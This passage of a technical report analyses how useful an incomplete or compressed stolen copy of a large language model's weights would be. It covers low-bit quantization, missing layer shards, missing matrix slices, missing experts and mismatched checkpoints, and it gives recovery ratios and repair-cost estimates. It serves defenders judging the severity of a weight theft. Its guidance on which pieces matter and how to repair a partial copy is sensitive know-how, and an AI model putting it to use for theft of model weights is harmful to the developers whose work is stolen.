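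Their results support the idea that larger models lose less. At about two bits, a 14-billion-parameter model kept 97% of its MATH-500 score and 78% of its AIME score. This makes it more likely that Brown and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did badly because it got so little repair training.

The choice of training text matters too. Sukthanker and Cameron raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 47% to 73% by training it longer and including complete worked solutions, many of them written by the original model. A thief with only a coarse copy can get such solutions from the original only through whatever access the developer sells.

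Some newer compressed models score much closer to their originals, according to the companies that made them. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, from September 2026, reports that a 27-billion-parameter model kept 98.2% of its average score at 1.76 bits per weight. Syzygy Research's *Majorana 1* is a 5.59 GB version of a 26-billion-parameter model, which users expand into an ordinary checkpoint before running it, much as a thief would. Majorana 1 kept 98.7% of the original's score on mostly short tests, but 94.7% on tests where the model works as an agent over many steps, and 91% on the programming test DeepSWE. Neither company subtracts the score a model would get by guessing, so the recovery ratios would be somewhat lower than these percentages.

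The evidence is weaker below one bit per weight. In *ShamAN-Q*, Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each matrix in several Qwen3 models with the product of two thinner matrices containing only +1 and −1, plus scaling factors. Going from about 1 bit per weight to 0.55 lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of reasoning tests from 49.7% to 41.0%. They also had trouble matching an earlier method's published results. For one small model at 0.8 bits, they got a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 42.2, compared with the 33.8 reported in the earlier paper.

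*LittleBit* (Kim, 2025) compressed a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 0.1 bits per weight. The result took up just under 0.9 GB, about 31 times smaller than the original, although 13 billion weights at 0.1 bits each would need only 0.16 GB. Most of the difference is probably the embedding table and output matrix, which together take up 0.66 GB at 16 bits. A thief who compressed only the layers would run into the same limit, although it matters less in very large models, where these two components are a smaller share of the total.

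### The miqu leak

In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model, leaked by a customer's employee, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had based the model on Meta's Llama 2. Reportedly, only compressed files circulated. Others worked mainly from a file that stored each weight in about five bits, which reduced its size from 140 GB to between 45 and 50 GB.

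The compressed files ran without repair. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in early user tests, miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

People soon modified the leaked miqu model. Someone expanded the weights to 16 bits, which doesn't restore the lost precision but produces a file that ordinary training software can use. According to Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, another user trained this version further and released it as Senku, which scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a 120-billion-parameter model that a user made by alternating layers of miqu with layers of another model. Others compressed the leaked file again, including to a two-bit format, as Hugging Face's *Miqu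 1 70b Requant iMat* records.

Mistral's full-precision weights apparently stayed private, but people could still run, retrain and combine the leaked five-bit copy much as they could an official release. Five bits per weight is mild compression, though, so this case is weak evidence of how useful a copy at one or two bits would be.

### What a byte count can show

An investigator who knows how many bytes left and how many weights the model has can work out the average number of bits per weight if the copy is complete. For a 70-billion-parameter model, whose 16-bit weights take up 140 GB, the possibilities look like this:

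| Data taken | Share of the 16-bit weights | Bits per weight if complete | Nearest test of a complete copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 GB | 25% | 4 | Little loss on most tests |
| 18 GB | 13% | 2 | 14B model kept 97% on MATH-500, 78% on AIME |
| 10 GB | 7% | 1.15 | 1.5B model recovered 95% on MMLU after repair |
| 5 GB | 4% | 0.58 | 1.5B model recovered 74% on MMLU after repair |
| 0.9 GB | 0.6% | 0.1 | Llama 3 70B: weights stayed close, ability untested |

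Researchers disagree somewhat about the first row. Sukthanker and Cameron describe formats above three bits as close to lossless, but the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) cites work in which four-bit models did significantly worse on complex tasks. Either way, a thief with 35 GB could have a capable model, so recording the theft as a quarter of the weights would be a mistake.

A small file may be the original model, because some developers now train models in low-bit formats from the start. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model with 26.4 billion parameters, most of them trained and released in a four-bit format. The model takes up about 20 GB. An investigator who assumed two bytes per weight would expect 53 GB and conclude that a thief with the complete model had only 38% of it.

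Labels such as "2-bit" are not a reliable guide to size either, because they often describe only some of the weights. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) notes that supposedly one-bit models often use two to four bits per weight overall. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a "1.58-bit" model that takes up about 6.47 bits per parameter on disk, because its large embedding table stays at 16 bits. The same weights can also be stored losslessly in files of different sizes. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Dubey (2026) repacked models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1, and reduced one from the usual 1.625 bits per weight to 1.485.

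A byte count is therefore more useful for ruling out a complete copy than for confirming one. There is little evidence that a copy of the whole model would still be useful below about a thirtieth of its 16-bit size, or 5 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Above that, an investigator can't tell from the total alone whether the thief has part of the model or all of it. Even 140 GB, the full 16-bit size, could consist entirely of optimizer state. The investigator also needs to know which files the thief opened, whether the developer kept compressed copies for serving users, and whether the affected machines ran any unexplained computation before the transfer.

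## When whole layers are missing

If the 80-layer Llama model is split by layer into eight shards, a thief who lacks the fifth has layers 1 to 40 and 51 to 80. A program can pass the output of layer 40 directly to layer 51. In many models, a gap of that size barely lowers scores on factual questions but does more harm to their mathematics, programming and long answers. Further training can undo much of the harm for a small fraction of the original training cost. But nearly all the evidence for this comes from researchers who chose which layers to remove.

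### Why a model can run with a gap

If $x_0$ is a token's vector from the embedding table and $f_\ell$ is the correction that layer $\ell$ adds to the vector it receives, then

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$$

and the vector that leaves the top of a model with $L$ layers is

$$x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \dots + f_L(x_{L-1})$$

Removing a layer deletes one term from this sum. It also changes the later terms, because each later layer receives a slightly different vector. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model will tolerate this if the deleted term is small compared with the running total.

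Suppose the vector has only two numbers. Halfway up the model it is (10, 0), and the next layer adds (0, 1) to make (10, 1). Most current models rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer uses it, so only its direction matters. These two vectors differ in direction by about 6 degrees, so if the layer that adds (0, 1) is missing, the layer after it still gets nearly the right input. Near the bottom of the model, where the vector is still short, adding (0, 1) might turn (1, 0) into (1, 1), a change of 45 degrees.

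A gap of ten layers does more damage. If the ten missing corrections each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, they add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, which would have turned (10, 0) by 18 degrees. If they all point the same way, they would have turned it by 45 degrees.

Men, Xu and colleagues (*ShortGPT*, 2024) explain why the vector should be long in the upper layers. In an untrained model that rescales its input this way, the vector's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each correction stays about the same size. They found that deep layers in trained models also change their input very little. The last layer is an exception. Removing it from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Almost all of the increase came from losing the layer's feed-forward part, which they think works with the output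 matrix to choose the next token.

Layers in the middle of a model depend little on each other. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) describes running neighbouring layers in pairs on the same input, so that neither could use the other's output. Doing this from layer 4 to layer 29 of a 32-layer model raised perplexity by only 2.9. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on one another. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters similarly underuse their depth.

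The layers depend on one another, however. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) isolates the part of a layer's correction that arises only when several layers work together. In all 35 comparisons, deleting that part raised perplexity more than deleting a random part of the same size. The damage also compounds as more layers are removed. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing one layer from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, removing two raised it by 11.8%, and removing three raised it by 22.3%.

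### Scores on knowledge tests

Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers from seven open-weight models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They picked the block whose output was most similar to its input, then retrained the shortened model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. MMLU scores stayed nearly flat up to a threshold and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The threshold was about 45% to 55% of the layers for the Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. The largest Llama 2 model could lose more than 30 of its 80 layers before its score collapsed. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens, so even the longer retraining used less than 0.02% as much data.

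Some models still do well on MMLU when layers are missing, even without repair. Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its score fell from 55.0% to 54.7% without retraining. (Their introduction gives the second figure as 52.2%.) They also tested a compressed copy of the 7-billion-parameter model with four of its 32 layers missing, the same share as one shard in eight. Its score fell from 43.2% to 41.6%, a recovery ratio of 91%.

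MMLU scores don't reflect most of the damage from missing layers. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from the compressed copy, it scored 43.4% on MMLU, slightly above the original, but its perplexity rose from 8 to 41. The same cut lowered the uncompressed version's score on a summarization test from 19.4 to 0.7. Replacing the missing layers with small new networks and retraining raised that score only to 4.9.

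### Mathematics, programming and long answers

Performance on multi-step tasks drops sooner. Gromov and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, began to fall as soon as they removed any layers.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) tested a much longer repair in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. They removed 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 15 trillion tokens, then trained the remaining half on 94 billion tokens to match the intact model's probabilities for each next token. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on roughly 90,000 answers written by the intact model.

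In this table the recovery ratio is in brackets, and the guessing score on GSM8K is taken as 0%.

| Model | Layers removed | Repair | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 of 32 | 90,000 answers | 67.9% → 66.8% (97%) | 79.3% → 60.1% (76%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 7 of 28 | 90,000 answers | 74.1% → 40.4% (31%) | 89.4% → 29.4% (33%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 16 of 32 | 94 billion tokens | 65.3% → 58.7% (84%) | 48.6% → 16.8% (35%) |
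| The same, after instruction training | 16 of 32 | 94 billion tokens, then further training | 69.4% → 61.2% (82%) | 83.8% → 71.1% (85%) |

A model's knowledge doesn't always survive the loss of layers. Shrestha and colleagues report that the shortened Qwen model kept about 80% of its average score on multiple-choice tests, but that average includes the points a model would get by guessing. On MMLU alone, it kept less than a third of its score above guessing.

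The shortened models do worse partly because they make mistakes in very simple steps. Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether it predicted the right digit next. Accuracy fell from 96% to 37% when they removed seven layers, and the repair brought it back to 74%. On a test of closing the last bracket in a line of code, accuracy fell from 85% to 40% and recovered only to 49.5%. These errors add up over a long task. If a solution needs ten such sums and the errors are independent, a model that gets 96% of sums right will get all ten right in 66% of solutions, and one that gets 74% right will do so in 5%.

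More repair data raised some scores and lowered others. With ten times as many answers, Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 29% to 48%, but its score on a programming test fell from 32% to 21%, and its average over four generation tests hardly changed. Training on answers to GSM8K's own practice problems, with a different choice of layers to remove, raised Qwen's GSM8K score to 65%. Shrestha and colleagues present this as the more favourable setting, but Llama reached only 51.5% in it, below the 60.1% it reached with general data. These scores are therefore not an upper limit on what repair can achieve.

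The last two rows of the table suggest that later training matters as much as the repair. NVIDIA published the half-depth Llama after repairing it with 94 billion tokens of training. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned that checkpoint on their general data, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. NVIDIA's fine-tuning, which included a stage on mathematics and code, brought it to 71.1%. Some of that score probably reflects new skills from the extra training rather than recovered ones, but a thief would benefit either way. Programming ability recovered less well, with NVIDIA's version scoring 42.7% on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 72.6% for the full model.

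A milder cut to a larger model caused almost no measurable loss. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), NVIDIA cut a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion parameters. It removed 20 of the model's 118 layers, counting attention, feed-forward and a third type of layer separately, along with a small part of each remaining feed-forward layer. Repairing the model took about one three-hundredth of the tokens needed to train such a model from scratch. *Puzzle* (2024) reports that the repaired model kept 99.94% of the original's average accuracy on four tests, including GSM8K. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA used a similar method to reduce a reasoning model from 12 to 9 billion parameters. The smaller model matched or beat Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model of about the same size.

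GSM8K problems take only a few steps, so longer chains of reasoning may be more fragile than its scores indicate. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even a few layers could wipe out the gains a model makes by reasoning for longer, while its scores on knowledge tests stayed stable. The shortened models often got stuck in loops and checked their own work less, and small-scale fine-tuning did little to help. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether a repaired model can still complete a day-long software task, which is what a thief might want from a leading model in 2026.

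### Layers that nobody chose

The researchers had three advantages that a thief lacks. They removed the layers that mattered least, they kept the embedding table and output matrix, and most of them could use the intact model as a teacher during repair.

Which layers are missing can matter a great deal. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports three trials that each removed four random layers, an eighth of the total, from a Mistral model. Perplexity ranged from 8.7, at which the model is still usable, to 134.7. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six random layers from a small 24-layer Qwen model multiplied perplexity by about 640,000. The same paper attributes the worst results in a related model to the loss of critical early layers.

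Random draws scatter the missing layers through the model, but a thief without one shard is missing a single run of layers, which may do less damage. Sreenivas and colleagues compared two ways of removing 16 layers from Llama 3.1 8B without retraining. The model scored 59.5% on a two-choice test of common sense when the missing layers formed a single block, and 50%, the same as guessing, when they were scattered and each had been picked because it seemed unimportant by itself.

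A missing layer does the most damage at the beginning of the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a 28-layer model that sorts text into categories instead of generating it. Deleting only the first layer changed 70% of its decisions and left it 30% accurate, almost as much damage as deleting every second layer. Deleting only the second, third or fourth layer changed 13%, 9% and 8% of decisions, respectively. Sreenivas and colleagues also found that the layers at the beginning and end of Llama 3.1 8B mattered most.

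The closest published parallel to a missing shard comes from research on machines that fail during training. *All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes replacing a lost group of layers with a weighted average of the groups on either side, then continuing to train. This works for groups in the middle, but the first and last groups have only one neighbour and do a different job from the rest. Replacing them with a copy of that neighbour caused a large drop in performance. The method also relies on the rest of the training run to repair the damage, so it doesn't show how much compute someone would need to restore a finished model.

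It is less clear how much a thief would lose by having no intact model to learn from. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion and retrained it in two ways with equal computing power. It scored 37.8% on MMLU when the intact model was its teacher, but 24.6% when it trained on ordinary text alone, which was no better than guessing or starting from random weights. But this pruning removed almost three quarters of the weights, mostly by making the layers narrower. When fewer layers were missing, Gromov and colleagues restored MMLU scores by training on web text without a teacher, though performance on mathematics remained worse. A thief who can query the live model can use it as a partial substitute for the teacher.

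### The embedding table and the output matrix

A program can skip a missing layer, but it can't run the model without the embedding table or the output matrix, even though both are small.

If a model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, training software may keep one copy with the first layers and another with the last. A thief who lacks the first shard could then still find the embedding table in the last shard.

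Researchers have trained new embedding tables while leaving every layer unchanged, usually to adapt a model to another language. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) explains the underlying assumption that the table holds the meanings of words in one language, while the layers do more general reasoning. The results are mixed. *As Good as New* (2020) trained new Italian and Dutch tables for the English model GPT-2. Perplexity fell to 44 and 49 with the small version of GPT-2, but only to 81 and 185 with the medium version, although its layers were better. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) found that a multilingual model with a table trained from random numbers did much worse than the unmodified model in every experiment.

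*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a larger, more recent attempt that also fell short. The developers added tokens for poorly covered languages to a model that uses one matrix for input and output. They trained only the new rows on 600 billion tokens, 4% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, but then had to train the whole model further to make full use of those rows.

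A thief's task would be easier in some ways, because the thief wants to restore the same vocabulary the layers were trained with, in the same languages, and can train the layers too once the new table is roughly right. The output matrix should be easier to replace than the embedding table. The layers below it still produce the right vectors, so the thief only has to train the matrix to match each vector to a token, whereas a faulty embedding table corrupts the input to every layer. No one appears to have published an experiment that deleted either matrix from a modern model and measured the cost of restoring it.

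### Seven shards out of eight

If one of the eight shards of the 80-layer model is missing, and each shard is equally likely to be the missing one, there is a 75% chance that it is one of the six in the middle. In that case, the thief has both ends of the model but lacks ten consecutive layers.

Such a copy would probably run and keep most of its factual knowledge. The fifth, sixth and seventh shards are the easiest to do without, because they come from the upper half of the model, where layers change the vector least. Losing the second shard, which holds layers 11 to 20, is riskier. The best guide to how well the copy would handle multi-step work after a modest repair is a series of tests by Shrestha and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B kept 80% of its average score on four generation tests with three of its 32 layers missing, and 70% with six missing. Losing an eighth of the layers, or four of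 32, falls between those two cases. Qwen kept between 70% and 80% with three of its 28 layers missing, and between 55% and 70% with five missing, depending on which layers were removed.

A fuller repair of a middle gap might take 0.3% to 5% as much training as the original model. The lower figure is NVIDIA's result for the 56-billion-parameter model, which lost a larger share of its layers than the stolen model but had a teacher and a good choice of layers to remove. Repairing the half-depth Llama took 0.6% of the original tokens, or 1.3% counting the earlier step of adapting the intact model to NVIDIA's data. The upper figure is a judgement that allows the thief about 15 times NVIDIA's share to make up for an unlucky gap and the lack of a teacher.

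If the first or last shard is missing, the thief has to replace ten important layers and a matrix, and the range is closer to 2% to 30%, though this is little more than a guess. The lower end assumes that the thief can restore the matrix with less training than the 600 billion tokens used to add new vocabulary. The surviving 70 layers still fit together, which is one reason to think that repair would take less training than starting again. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), Pluralis Research estimated that even when its method had deliberately made the pieces incompatible, repair would take at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

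For a model that cost $50 million to train and has no cheaper substitute, these ranges imply a repair cost of $150,000 to $2.5 million if a middle shard is missing and $1 million to $15 million if an end shard is missing. The incomplete copy would then be worth at least 95% as much as a complete one in the first case and at least 70% as much in the second, provided the repair restores the capability the thief wants. These estimates are extrapolated from models with at most 56 billion parameters and from tests much shorter than the tasks leading models now perform. They also leave out the cost of the instructions, worked solutions and practice tasks that a thief would need to restore post-trained skills.

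The developer has the complete model, so it can delete the same ten layers and test what the thief's unrepaired copy can do, rather than rely on these ranges. Shrestha and colleagues found that the layers whose loss most harmed mathematics and programming differed between model families, so testing the stolen model itself gives much better evidence than an average over other models.

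## When part of every layer is missing, or the pieces do not match

If training software sliced every matrix across the Llama model's eight shards, a thief missing one shard has all 80 layers, but each layer lacks an eighth of its attention heads and feed-forward units. (A unit is one number in the long feed-forward list, along with the weights that produce it and those that use it.) A program can run this copy by treating the missing weights as zeros. The copy may well work better than one missing the same share of whole layers, but nearly all the evidence comes from tests that removed the least important units.

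### A small error in every layer

Each part of a layer adds up eight terms, one from each shard. If the terms are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their sum is $\sqrt{8}$ times as long as each one. Dropping one term then causes an error of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 35%, of the sum's length. If all eight terms point the same way, the error is 12.5%.

A gap of ten layers also removes an eighth of all the terms, but the layers below the gap still produce exactly the right output. If layers 41 to 50 are missing, only the 30 layers above them receive a faulty input. If a slice of every layer is missing instead, layer 1 already gets its correction wrong, while the vector is still short and an error can easily change its direction. Every later layer then receives a faulty input and adds its own error.

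On the other hand, each layer can still do most of its computation, and this seems to matter more. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of loss in models that take both images and text. With 15% to 30% removed and no repair, models missing part of every layer did better than models missing whole layers. For one model at 15%, the advantage was only 2.2% overall but 31.5% on tasks where it had to write out an answer. The paper also cites work on language models that found a similar pattern on GSM8K.

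The strip missing from the embedding table could cause more trouble than the strips missing from the layers. If it is an eighth of the rows, the copy can't process an eighth of the tokens in its vocabulary. Tokenizers usually give common pieces of text the lowest numbers, so losing the first strip would affect almost every sentence, while losing the last would mostly affect rare words. If the strip is an eighth of the columns, every token keeps seven eighths of its embedding values.

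### Why random losses do more harm

A large model can lose many units and still perform well if someone chooses those units carefully, but a thief cannot choose which units are missing. *Towards Efficient Automatic Self-Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing 30% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests by 0.80%, and removing half lowered it by 3.80%.

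*AutoAssumption* (2026) reports that zeroing the smallest 10% of individual weights in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised perplexity only from 5.68 to 5.81. Zeroing the smallest 40% raised it to 8.59, but the best method for choosing which 40% to zero kept it to 6.08.

These results are a poor guide to random losses because small weights contribute little to the output. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, the smallest eighth account for only 0.1% of the sum of their squares, and dropping them changes the output by about 3% of its length. A random eighth accounts for 12.5% of that sum, and dropping it changes the output by about 35%, the same error as a missing slice whose terms are unrelated.

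Removing weights does more harm when there is even a mild restriction on which ones can be removed. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), removing the least important weights from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised perplexity from 5.83 to 8.96. When the software had to remove exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, perplexity rose to 21.58.

The surviving attention heads may not make up for the lost ones either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing half of the eligible heads from models of several sizes. The rest of the model partly compensated when the removed heads included many that look up information from earlier in the text, though less in larger models. When the heads were chosen at random, the compensation averaged about zero.

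Further training can restore a lot of lost ability. *Small LLMs* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B with its width cut in half, again by removing chosen units. After further training on 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what Meta used to train the original, the model averaged 66.3% on eight tests where guessing would score about 34%. A model of the same size trained from random weights scored 46.8% after the same amount of training and 55.5% after three times as much. Most of the retrained model's ability therefore came from the surviving weights.

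Losing one slice is a much smaller loss than losing half the width, but the missing units are arbitrary and part of the embedding table is missing too. The range suggested earlier for a missing middle group of layers, 0.3% to 5% of the original training, seems reasonable here too, with the upper half more likely. This is a judgement, because no published experiment appears to have removed an arbitrary eighth of every matrix from a large model and measured how much training the repair took.

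### Gaps in a flat list

If the software joined each layer's matrices end to end and cut the result into eight ranges, losing one range leaves some matrices intact and others badly damaged. The harm depends heavily on which range is missing.

Two of the three feed-forward matrices in each Llama layer each turn the vector into a longer list of 28,672 numbers. The program multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and the third matrix shortens the result. Suppose the missing range takes 107 million weights, an eighth of the layer's total, from one of the lengthening matrices. About 13,000 numbers in that matrix's list become zero, so the matching numbers in the other list have no effect. The thief loses the use of nearly half the layer's feed-forward units. With matrix slicing, the same number of missing weights would have disabled only 3,584 units, plus some attention heads.

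The repair may be easier than that suggests, because training has to fill in only one of the three matrices. The thief still has the matching weights in the other two, which limit what the missing weights could have been.

A gap at the start of the list does far more damage because it removes the attention matrices, which determine which earlier positions to draw on and what to copy from them. If every layer lacks these, no information moves between positions, and the copy has to predict each token from only the one before it. It couldn't answer even a simple question until the thief had rebuilt attention in all 80 layers.

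### When the router picks a missing expert

Many leading models contain sub-networks called experts. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) notes that when one of the chips running such a model fails, all the experts on it become unreachable. Stealing an incomplete set of shards has a similar effect, so research on these failures is closely relevant.

The router picks the experts with the highest scores for each token. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a number called a gate, which depends on the score, and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, uses eight per token and is missing eight. If the router picks all the experts equally often, it will pick at least one missing expert for about two thirds of tokens.

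A program can handle this by ruling out the missing experts before the router chooses, so that the next-best expert takes the empty place. The error is the difference between what the two experts would have added. *REAP the Experts*, from the chip company Cerebras, derives a limit on its size. If the missing expert $j$ had gate $g_j$ and output $f_j$, and its substitute's output is $f_i$, the error from the swap is at most

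$$g_j\left(\|f_j\| + \|f_i\|\right)$$

where the double bars stand for length. In models that combine many experts with small gates, each swap can do only a little harm.

The program also has to set the substitutes' gates. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four experts that score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, of which the layer uses two. If the first is missing, the layer uses the second and third. Their gates can stay at 0.3 and 0.2, or the program can recalculate them as if the first expert had never existed, which gives 0.5 and 0.33. With half the experts removed, the better choice in all four models tested was the one that matched the original training. In two of the models, the wrong choice lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on how many experts were missing. The wrong setting can therefore make a stolen copy look more damaged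 than it is.

### How much ability survives without some experts

The best evidence on a very large model comes from *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which Huawei engineers disabled experts in DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and tested it without repair. They disabled experts at even intervals, such as every eighth one, in one set of trials, and the experts the model used most on the test in question in the other. Recovery ratios are in brackets.

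| Experts lost | Which ones | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.5% | 64.1% |
| 1 in 8 | Evenly spaced | 82.3% (96%) | 58.9% (92%) |
| 1 in 4 | Evenly spaced | 79.1% (91%) | 53.4% (83%) |
| 1 in 2 | Evenly spaced | 79.1% (91%) | 52.3% (82%) |
| 1 in 8 | Most used | 80.3% (93%) | 54.0% (84%) |
| 1 in 4 | Most used | 76.0% (86%) | 31.8% (50%) |
| 1 in 2 | Most used | 58.4% (56%) | 11.1% (17%) |

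Removing evenly spaced experts is the better guide to theft, since a missing shard is unlikely to contain exactly the experts that matter most for one task. By that measure, a thief missing one shard in eight has a model that works almost as well as the original on these tests before any repair, if every shard has its own copy of everything except the experts.

Programming ability suffers much more from arbitrary losses. The next table combines results from *Half the Experts, All the Code*, which used HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions, and *REAP the Experts*, which used SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. None of the models were repaired.

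| Model | Test | Experts removed | How they were chosen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | HumanEval+ | 50% | Best rule tested | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | HumanEval+ | 50% | At random | 89.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | HumanEval+ | 50% | Best rule tested | 92.7% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | HumanEval+ | 50% | At random | 92.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench | 50% | Best rule tested | 54.0% | 53.6% |
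| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench | 50% | Least used | 54.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | SWE-bench | 25% | Best rule tested | 55.4% | 58.0% |
| Kimi K2 | SWE-bench | 25% | Least used | 55.4% | 0% |

The random scores are averages over three draws, none of which came close to the best rule. Removing the least-used experts reduced the SWE-bench scores of two of the largest open-weight models to zero. A rarely used expert can still be essential when the router selects it. *SHAPE* (2026), which proposes a later selection method, also found that random selection did worse than choosing by frequency of use or by router score.

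An assessor who measures only perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, can miss this damage completely. The Qwen model with a random half of its experts had a lower (better) perplexity on code than the intact model, 4.82 against 5.38, although it could no longer write most of the functions.

For a thief who wants a programming agent, the loss becomes serious somewhere between an eighth and a half of the experts, but it is hard to say where. Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from three models of 7 to 16 billion parameters. They used general text to choose which experts to remove, and replaced each one with its average output. The models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and 0% to 17% of their programming scores. DeepSeek V3 kept 83% of its GSM8K score after losing a quarter of its experts. It may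 have done better because it is much larger, or because the next-best expert is a better substitute than a fixed average.

Losing a single expert can also ruin a model. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 1,664 experts across its layers, and Ali and colleagues found that one rule for choosing which experts to remove ruined the model because it removed one particular expert. When they kept that expert and removed the other 831 the rule had chosen, the model still worked. Such "super experts" produce unusually large numbers that later layers rely on. If a model has one super expert and the thief is missing one shard in eight, the chance that the thief lacks that expert is one in eight.

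Repair can take little computing when the surviving experts are good ones. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Anik Jha removed three quarters of the Qwen model's experts, using the best rule for choosing them, which lowered its HumanEval+ score to 78.7%. Jha then trained the router and some of the shared parts, but none of the experts, on 1,863 answers written by the intact model. The training took less than three hours on one desktop machine and raised the score to 84.1%, recovering about half of the loss. On a second programming test, it recovered only 23% of the loss. Jha did not try to repair the models that had lost experts at random, whose scores had fallen much further.

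### Pieces saved at different times

A thief who copies a checkpoint slowly, or from several machines, may end up with shards from different training steps. Whether the shards fit together depends on how far the weights moved between those steps. Adam changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. If the learning rate is 0.00001 and a typical weight is about 0.02, a hundred steps can change that weight by up to about 5%, but usually change it less because the changes partly cancel.

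Research on averaging models suggests that pieces of closely related checkpoints are compatible. Developers sometimes average several checkpoints from one run to improve an unfinished model, which would not work if the checkpoints were very different. *REAP the Experts* summarizes earlier findings that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can often be averaged without harm, while models with no common checkpoint need extra adjustment. It also found that fine-tuning changes an expert much less than typical experts in the same layer differ from each other. A shard from shortly before post-training might therefore fit reasonably well with shards from shortly after it.

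Swapping in one of eight shards from another checkpoint is in some ways a smaller change than averaging the two checkpoints. If the checkpoints are a distance $d$ apart and every shard changed by a similar amount, their average is $d/2$ from each of them. A copy with seven shards from the first checkpoint and one from the second is $d/\sqrt{8}$, or about $0.35d$, from the first. But averaging experiments test models on the straight line between two checkpoints, and the mixed copy isn't on that line, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. An assessor should still assume that shards saved a few hundred steps apart make a usable model.

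Shards from two separate training runs cannot be expected to fit together, even if the runs used the same design and data. Each run develops its own arrangement of heads and units, and nothing makes the 500th unit in one model do the same job as the 500th in another. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) moved heads and units between layers in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model. Misplacing 5% of the weights lowered its MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%, a recovery ratio of 52%, although all the weights were still in the file. A thief may therefore get a better model by leaving a gap than by filling it with a mismatched piece.

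### Changing the weights without changing the model

A developer can create such mismatches on purpose. The order of the units in a feed-forward part is arbitrary, as long as both matrices use the same order. If $P$ is a matrix that only rearranges the units, then

$$f(XA)\,B = f(XAP)\,P^{\top}B$$

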